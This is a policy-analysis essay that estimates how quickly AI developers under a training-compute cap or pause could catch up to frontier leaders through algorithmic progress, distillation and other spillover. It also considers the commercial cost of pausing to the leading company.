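A follower held under a compute cap can still reach the leaders' present level if its algorithms become efficient enough. How long this takes depends mostly on the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Estimates of that factor range from below 2 to 60.

### Effective compute and the catch-up time

In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), a newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. For a developer whose training runs stay at a cap, C, this gives:

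E = C × A(t)

A(t) is the developer's efficiency after t years divided by its efficiency today, so A(0) = 1. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, A(t) = g^t.

Suppose the best existing model took F operations to train with today's methods. The developer under the cap matches it when its own effective compute reaches F:

C × g^t = F

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the catch-up time in years:

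t = ln(F / C) / ln(g)

Training Grok 4 is estimated to have taken roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To match it under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, a developer would need algorithms 50 times as efficient. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would need to be only 5 times as efficient.

| Yearly factor (g) | Years to catch up under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to catch up under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP |
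|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Raising the cap tenfold saves the follower about two years if g is 3, but only about seven months if g is 60.

The formula assumes that the follower already trains at the cap and that both developers start with equally efficient methods. The second assumption can be badly wrong. Grok 4 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025. Twelve weeks later, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored slightly higher, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. xAI probably used far more compute than other developers would have needed for the same result, since algorithms did not improve a hundredfold in twelve weeks.

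The formula should therefore use the ratio of effective compute. If the follower's methods are already five times as efficient as the leader's, the factor of 50 shrinks to 10. At 6× a year, the follower needs 1.3 years instead of 2.2.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Aaron Scher distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the highest level of capability that anyone can reach with a given amount of compute.

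Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because researchers can look for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. To measure frontier progress, they have to guess, for example, how well the methods of 2020 would have worked with the compute of 2025.

Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier. A follower knows that its goal is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Ho points out that distillation lowers the cost of reaching a known capability but doesn't help the leading developer surpass its own best model.

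The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a leader worried about losing its lead in a pause, because its followers are heading for a level it has already reached. Once they draw level, the frontier rate determines how fast they could pull ahead. It also determines how far the leaders would advance under a universal cap. The estimates of both rates come from years when the leaders kept advancing, so they may not hold if the leaders stop.

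### From 3× to 6× a year

One of the first measurements of algorithmic progress came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the operations needed to train a classifier as good as AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system. That number fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 per year.

The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each one's size, training data and date. It found that every 8.4 months developers needed only half as much pretraining compute to get the same performance, with a 95% confidence interval running from 4.5 months to 14.3, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is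 an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), usually rounded to 3×.

This figure is now mainly of historical interest. It covers only pretraining and stops before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill of the research organisation METR argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or much too low, and Ho accepts that the criticism may be devastating.

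Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then related each model's capability to its training compute, F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

In this equation, k is the benefit of using more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They are hard to tell apart because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. The researchers therefore used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models differ in compute but share a training recipe, so the differences in capability reveal k.

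The average value of k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, every year.

The result depends on twelve Llama models. The estimated improvement was 4× a year for Llama 2 and 20× a year for Llama 3.1, with confidence intervals running from 1× to 50×. A follower under a compute cap would never catch up at 1×, but would close a 50-fold gap in one year at 50×.

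The researchers also estimated k from every model with known compute, which lowered their result to between 2.7× and 3.5×, but they expect this method to overstate the effect of compute. They also looked directly for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. This gave a median of 10×, with results from 2× to 400×, and they considered it quite unreliable.

### The dispute over 16× to 60× a year

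Scher also used the direct method and had more confidence in it. He took models from 2023 to 2025 and a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each score, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before it. A line through those models shows how fast the required compute fell.

The median across the scores was 16× a year. A weighted average gave 57×, which Scher rounded to 60×. After considering other evidence, he estimated 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

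The 60× figure depends heavily on one score. For models scoring at least 45, the line implies a fall of about 30,000× a year. Without that score, the weighted average drops from 57× to about 25×, much closer to the median and to Scher's own estimate.

As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models released seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the older Qwen2.5-72B using about a tenth as much training compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of more than 40× a year. However, the newer model is a reasoning model and used about seven times as many tokens to answer the same test questions.

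Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, disputed the analysis. He first suggested that the high figures came from Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and recalculated. The median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×, so Shah withdrew the objection.

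Shah also thought the method overstated progress for three other reasons:

- Developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks.
- Benchmarks become more contaminated as time passes.
- Later models are more likely to have reasoning training, which raises their scores partly by spending more compute on each answer.

Scher agreed that the first two were important limitations. On the third, he replied that reasoning training is a better algorithm, just as earlier architectures were. He accepted that the comparison might be unfair if compute had only moved from training to inference, but he didn't think this mattered much for dangerous uses, because running a model is cheap compared with what a serious attacker can spend. Shah answered that the cost of inference matters for ordinary commercial work.

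Scher and Shah ended up with fairly similar views. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached its Artificial Analysis score in September 2025 with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher expected that within a year some model would reach about the same score with a twentieth of that compute, and Shah expected about a thirteenth. Artificial Analysis has since changed its scale, so current scores don't show whose forecast was closer.

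Ho's best guess in his 2026 post is that algorithms improve about 10× a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. For catch-up progress as it has happened since 2023, 6× to 25× a year seems reasonable. At that rate, a follower would need 1.2 to 2.2 years to make up a factor of 50, which is far longer than a pause of a few months but within the length of pause that many supporters want.

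A cap on training compute also leaves a gap, because it does not limit inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2023 estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts inference compute about tenfold. By the same estimate, a follower with one-fiftieth of the training compute might compensate by using roughly 7 to 50 times as much compute on each answer. This would work only on some tasks and within limits, and it would be expensive with many users.

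### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates treat efficiency as depending only on the date. If it also depends on the size of the training run, a developer limited to runs of a fixed size may improve much more slowly.

The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two, and together they came to less than 10×. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another 10×, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained at small scale.

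The researchers then trained models of different sizes to compare the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at the weaker of two performance levels and 29 times as efficient at the stronger one. Because the advantage grew with compute, a developer that adopted the transformer once and then only scaled it up would appear to have made algorithmic progress every year.

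A second improvement of this kind was a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute levels and could explain a 3,360× gain. The two improvements made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

Both changes are now standard practice. A follower capped at 10²⁵ FLOP therefore already has whatever gains they offer at that scale, and would need new ideas to improve further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the yearly rates implied by this work as 1.5× at small scale and 2.5× at frontier scale. At 1.5×, closing a 50-fold gap would take almost ten years.

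That rate is probably an underestimate for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's, and extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. They left out post-training and relied on rough estimates from other papers for the gains from better data. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before his post without much growth in training compute, which algorithms whose gains depend on scale cannot explain.

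*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for slow progress at a fixed size. It estimates the highest score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, using results from about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from older models still fitted newer ones. The limit kept rising steadily only in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with algorithms improving 16× a year in all areas, though a limit can also stay the same because a benchmark has little room left for higher scores.

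An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows what could happen if compute stopped growing altogether. In their extreme example, capability follows this formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only as long as A is smaller than T. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become, and only more compute can raise it.

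They also suggest that this might not happen, because researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever more compute. Under a lasting cap, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Progress could then slow sharply when the cap took effect and recover a few years later. Past data cannot show how strong the recovery would be, because leading developers have never had to work under such a limit.

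### Better data and the need for experiments

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but Ho doubts that their architectures differ enough to explain a gain that large. He thinks much of the gain came from better data. Developers now filter training text carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use strong models to generate more examples.

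Distillation shows how large algorithmic gains can be. DistilBERT, an early language model distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT itself.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, is more sceptical about algorithms. Apart from the transformer, it credits improvements in the core learning method with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. It also discusses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. The author roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning methods, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9× a year. The author admits to having no experience training language models, and GPT-2 was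 small by today's standards, so this is weak evidence about models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers could keep improving their data under a cap on training compute, but followers may find good data harder to copy than a published algorithm. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for their models, and keep the results private. If data accounts for most of the progress, how fast a follower improves would depend on its budget for experts and its access to stronger models.

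Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent only 10% of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. The ratio seems to be similar at Chinese companies. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so researchers have to test ideas in large runs before relying on them.

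Under a universal cap on the size of each run, leaders would have an advantage in improving algorithms because they have more compute for experiments. The compute for one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for fifty runs of 10²⁵, so a company with that much could test dozens of ideas at a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. A follower with barely enough compute for one run at the cap would have to choose among ideas using much smaller tests. Skilled researchers might make up for some of the missing experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the evidence on this as inconclusive.

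### How much progress a cap would leave

These yearly factors can be turned into speeds relative to the old frontier pace, like those in the simple model of a pause. Capability scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5× a year. If efficiency improves by 6× a year, effective compute grows by 30×. A developer whose compute stays constant then keeps this share of the old pace:

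ln(6) / ln(30) = 53%

If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, better methods account for 41% of progress, and at 16× they account for 63%. The capability scores of Ho, Denain and colleagues imply a similar share of roughly 55%. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute.

At 53% of the old pace, a follower seven months behind a leader that had stopped would need about 13 months to catch up. Catching up would take longer if compute growth produced much of the apparent algorithmic progress. For example, if efficiency has been growing by 2.5× a year at the frontier but would grow by only 1.5× a year without more compute, the follower would move at 16% of the old pace and need more than three and a half years.

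A fixed cap becomes less effective over time, whichever rate is correct. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes a range of 3× to 60× a year for algorithmic progress and warns that developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models with less compute than any given threshold. Some proposals therefore lower the cap over time. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model, controlling AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

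### Diminishing returns and eventual convergence

Followers may also draw closer because extra compute gives the leaders diminishing returns. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even companies that scale their models exponentially faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage in capability.

The argument rests on how a model's error in predicting text falls with compute. Halving the part of this error that models can remove takes roughly 90 times as much compute. A follower with a fiftieth of the leader's effective compute therefore has about 1.8 times as much removable error. If the leader's removable error is 1, the follower's is 1.8, a difference of 0.8. Once both have 90 times as much effective compute, the errors are 0.5 and 0.9, a difference of 0.4. The difference eventually shrinks towards zero even if the leader's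 compute keeps growing faster than the follower's.

Whether this matters depends on what people want from the models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, proves that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. For measures that have no limit and grow reasonably regularly, the paper finds that the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

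They give the example of two software engineers. One wants code for tasks of a fixed length to be correct as often as possible. Once cheap models are right almost every time, this engineer gains little from a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that a model can finish with a tolerable risk of error. That length has no upper limit, so the model with more compute stays ahead. The ECI is a measure of this second kind, because it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If the leader's compute keeps growing faster than its rivals', its lead in index points grows too.

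How much a leader could lose by pausing depends on whether performance has a ceiling. If it does, followers will eventually approach the leader's level anyway, and a pause only makes that happen sooner. Without a ceiling, a leader that kept scaling could stay ahead indefinitely, but it might lose that advantage during a long pause. These results describe the very long run and give no dates. On some measures the gap widens before it narrows, so the results cannot show whether a follower would start to catch up during a pause of one or two years.

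## How much followers depend on the leaders' continued progress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He assumes that those projects would keep their speed even if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that they would also slow somewhat, because much of their progress depends on American progress. If so, the United States might be able to regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

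Spillover is everything a follower gains from a leader's progress. ChinaTalk compares it to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and needs far less energy to keep up.

### How progress spills over

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that a follower distilling a stronger model can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. If the leader stops training, followers can keep collecting answers from its existing models, which stay on sale, but they learn less as they approach those models' level. Followers seem to value new models highly. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

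Followers also rebuild methods that a leader has shown to work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times as much. Sometimes the leader's main contribution is to show which goal is worth pursuing. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. If the leader stopped, followers could keep working out the methods behind its last models, but they would have to find new methods themselves.

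Leaders pay high prices for new datasets and for practice environments, which are simulated tasks where a model acts and receives a score. ChinaTalk says suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers some months later, at much lower prices. During a pause, existing material would probably become even cheaper because the leaders would need less of it. Suppliers would then have less reason to build anything new.

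Researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions, taking their knowledge with them. Leaders tend to pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch adjusts for the cost of living. A pause might lead more researchers to join followers, because those who wanted to train larger models could no longer do so at the leaders.

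Followers also get ideas from papers and blog posts, and the rules of a pause could lead to more of these. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their safety research, some of which would probably also help followers build more capable models.

A follower that stole the leading model's weights would catch up immediately. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that well-resourced state-backed attackers can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot currently stop them. A leader's best model would still be worth stealing during a pause, though the leader could use the time to protect it.

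Most of these channels would behave differently if a leader kept training and only delayed the release of its models:

| Channel | If the leader stops training | If the leader only delays releases |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Continues, then fades as followers draw level | Followers learn from older models |
| Rebuilding proven methods | Fades once followers understand the last ones | Starts later |
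| Cheaper data and environments | Grows at first, then fades | Continues |
| Staff movement | Probably grows | Continues |
| Publications | Depends on the rules | Continues, perhaps later |
| Theft | Continues unless security improves | Continues, and may include unreleased models |

Chinese developers also depend on American chips. These will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and Chinese companies rent much of that power in other countries. A pause on training would not cut off this supply, and could even increase it if American developers rented fewer chips and cloud companies looked for other customers.

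### How much compute distillation saves

Spillover helps a follower catch up only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does. Epoch finds that copied methods help developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute only modestly, because leaders copy from followers too, and because a new training run takes perhaps three months, during which the leaders make further progress. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research.

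Distillation is more one-sided. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1, the resulting models needed several times less pretraining compute than other models to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the reduction was at least a hundredfold. These tests are narrow, and the reductions are smaller across a broad range of skills. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one of the techniques it used. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

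A student model's size limits how much it can learn through distillation. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. Students distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. IFP concludes that chip restrictions also make distillation less useful, because a follower that cannot train a large model cannot learn as much from a leader's model.

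### The scale of copying and the countermeasures

Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation campaigns by Chinese companies and considered them breaches of contract. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

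The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. He expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. McGuire, by contrast, claims that distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs. Anthropic's February figures give that claim little support, though DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models.

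The reported numbers then rose quickly. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, the local American station WDEZ reported. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Five Chinese companies together collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

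Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. That is a lot of material for post-training. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for a similar purpose, and Epoch notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

SCSP points out that no outsider has verified the counts. Some of the traffic may also have been unrelated to training. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, reports that many students and professors in China use Claude through a grey market, and that Qian thinks it is probably overblown to treat all such accounts as systematic distillation.

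American companies have since made copying harder, partly by hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures, which might cost it about 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

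Even a 99% cut might leave a follower with a useful amount of data. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens, and 1% of that is 15 billion, nearly four times what it takes to distil R1. But matching the newest models takes far more data than matching R1, and a follower learns less from answers without the reasoning behind them. Hiding the reasoning protects leaders least in coding, because customers still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes.

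### How many months of the gap distillation closes

ChinaTalk considers an IFP estimate the best work so far on how much distillation helps China. The leading American companies have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese companies, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

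A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute corresponds to 3.25 months in this estimate. Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips. This agrees with Epoch's view that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold.

IFP's report on automated AI research gives somewhat different figures: a compute advantage of about tenfold, a lead of about eight months, and roughly seven more months if distillation were stopped. The seven-month estimate comes from the US industry, which would benefit from restrictions on its rivals. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, the Hindustan Times reports. All three estimates imply that distillation cuts the lead roughly in half, but the evidence for them is thin. IFP based its 6.5-month estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments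 with R1, which is nearly two years old.

The 13 months is also sensitive to how fast the frontier moves. A 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. At 30-fold yearly growth (5× from compute and 6× from algorithms), the same advantage is worth less time:

12 × ln(16) / ln(30) = 9.8 months

Chinese models trail by about seven months, so all kinds of spillover together would then account for only about three.

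IFP's figures also imply that the other channels contribute little or nothing. Subtracting distillation's 6.5 months from the 13 months that Chinese developers would trail on their own leaves 6.5, which is close to the lag that researchers observe. If copied methods, cheap data and hired staff help as well, either distillation contributes less than 6.5 months or Chinese developers would be more than 13 months behind on their own. ChinaTalk leans towards the second explanation and estimates the gap without any spillover at 13 to 14 months.

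Some people take the steady lag as evidence of copying. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a consistent delay of a few months fits a cycle of distilling and releasing better than it fits independent research. Epoch's alternative explanation is that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the compute gap has. If the leader paused, followers would soon slow down if their pace depended on copying, but would catch up and then pass the leader if it depended on compute.

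### Reinforcement learning and home-grown methods

Lambert considers distillation useful but would not call it "a crucial factor" in what Chinese developers achieve in post-training. His main reason is the growing importance of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, so a follower can't replace them with another model's answers, and producing them takes most of the compute.

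The Hindustan Times draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, but distillation lets Chinese companies acquire the resulting skills without paying for the trial and error. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model.

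Both arguments are partly right, because distillation and reinforcement learning help at different stages. Reinforcement learning works badly on a model that almost never succeeds, because there are few successes to reinforce. Distillation trains the model on examples from a stronger one until it sometimes succeeds, and it can then improve through its own attempts. The examples make this first stage cheaper but are not essential. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning without them, although its output was harder to read. Chinese developers that lost access to American models could also pay human experts to write examples, which would be slower and more expensive.

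Some followers probably need distillation more than others. The blog Interconnected argues that independent companies distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology groups can use data from the groups' other businesses. It also observed that Anthropic had not caught any of the large groups distilling, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the biggest distillation campaign of all.

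Chinese developers have also found important methods of their own. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. AI Under Heaven credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in research on efficiency. ChinaTalk replies that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, and Epoch sees no reason to expect companies with less compute to innovate faster, since they can run fewer experiments. These replies help explain why China is behind, but they don't show that Chinese research would stop if American research did.

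ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven. If ByteDance obeys the ban and still keeps up with Alibaba and Moonshot, distillation can't be essential to Chinese progress. The new American countermeasures are a less clear test of this. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies could soon lose access to the chips they rent abroad, and a slowdown in China could then come from either less distillation or fewer chips.

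### What happens to followers when the leader slows down

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a follower would slow down. If distillation always closes half the distance between the leader's best model and the model the follower could build alone, a follower that would be 13 months behind on its own trails by 6.5 months. The estimate also rests on the assumption that the follower's own abilities keep improving at the old frontier pace.

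If the leader stops, then after six months the follower's own abilities are seven months short of the frontier and its actual model is 3.5 months short. Both distances reach zero after 13 months. The follower has covered 6.5 months of progress in 13, so it has moved at half the old pace. More generally, if the leader moves at a fraction p of the old pace, the follower's speed is:

s = (1 + p) / 2

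A follower would therefore slow down by half as much as the leader, which doubles the time it needs to catch up:

| Leader's speed | Months to draw level if the follower keeps its old pace | Months to draw level if it slows by half as much as the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 6.5 | 13 |
| Half the old pace | 13 | 26 |
| 80% of the old pace | 32.5 | 65 |

The slowdown might not begin at once, because a follower that is 6.5 months behind when the leader stops can still learn from all of that progress, and the models that embody it remain on sale. The follower could keep close to its old pace for several months and catch up well before month 13. But its own research partly depends on copied methods. If that research produced gains at only 80% of the old pace, catching up would take about 16 months.

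ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it, if American companies' inputs, such as compute, were limited. IFP's figures support this for a moderate cut. Halving American compute would reduce the country's compute advantage from 16-fold to eightfold. Its lead would eventually fall from 13 months to 9.75 without distillation, or from 6.5 to about five with it.

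Under the AI Futures Project's main example of a severe cut, companies could use at most 5% of their compute to make models more capable. A company that had been using half would have a tenth as much as before for this work, and a 16-fold advantage would shrink to 1.6-fold. By the same calculation, a 1.6-fold advantage is worth a lead of only about two months, or one month with distillation. The United States would lose its lead gradually, so it might keep most of it through a short period of such rules but not a long one.

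Delaying releases works differently because the leaders keep training. In ChinaTalk's example, American companies hold new models for an extra six months, and spillover is worth about six months to China. Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap in true capability would probably hold and might widen. Under the half-the-distance assumption, a follower would fall from 6.5 to 9.5 months behind the leaders' best internal models, but its lag behind the models customers could buy would shrink from 6.5 to 3.5 months. ChinaTalk accepts that such delays are not pacing, since the frontier advances as fast as before, but suggests combining them with limits on inputs. A paused leader that also withheld its newest model would give followers less to copy, as long as nobody stole the model.

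### Drawing level without passing

A model trained to reproduce another model's answers gets no correct examples for the tasks the other model fails. Epoch describes several ways for a follower to make up for a lack of compute, but only finding new methods and better data faster than the leaders gives it a chance to overtake them. Copying methods and distilling models mainly help it catch up. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as telling his staff that distilling Claude would at best keep closing the gap, and that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the original. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

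A follower that depends on the leader could take longer to overtake it during a long pause. Suppose a follower used distillation to reach the paused frontier in 6.5 months. If it were still more than six months from being able to reach that level on its own, it could stay there until about month 13 before passing it. A follower that reached the frontier at the same time without ever depending on the leader would pass it immediately and be 6.5 months ahead by month 13.

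The wait could be shorter, because a follower keeps what it has copied. It could start reinforcement learning from the level it had reached and use its better models to speed up its own research. Epoch accepts that catching up can make it easier to overtake later. A student model can also surpass its teacher model if its developer filters the examples carefully, combines several teachers or adds good training of its own. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and believes Anthropic did this largely by distilling Opus well.

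Chinese models may already have done the same in some areas. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models built through unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Strength in one area is much easier to achieve than a general lead, though. To move the frontier as a whole, a follower would have to work through the experiments and failed ideas that it had previously left to the leader, with far less compute.

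Spillover would also start to flow from followers to leaders. If Moonshot or DeepSeek overtook a paused American company and released its model's weights, the American company could study the model, copy its methods and distil it, then build on it with much more compute once the pause ended. It would learn far less from a follower that kept its best model closed, as Alibaba does with the larger Qwen 4.

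## What a paused company would lose to cheaper models

A company that stops training can go on selling the models it already has, so a pause doesn't end its revenue overnight. What it risks is commoditization: as other models reach the same level, customers have less and less reason to pay extra for this one. The most a company can charge is roughly:

highest price = price of the best cheaper substitute + value to the customer of the difference in quality

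A leader that keeps training renews the second term with every new model, but if it pauses, the term shrinks as followers get closer. The first term also tends to shrink, because anyone with enough hardware may sell access to an open-weight model, and hosts of the same model compete mainly on price.

China may be releasing open models partly to undermine the revenue of American frontier companies, which *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists as one of five motives. In its October prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that customers could switch to lower-cost or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning shows only that Anthropic considers the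 switch possible.

### The margin on a frozen model

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp handles other companies' spending and publishes statistics on what they buy.

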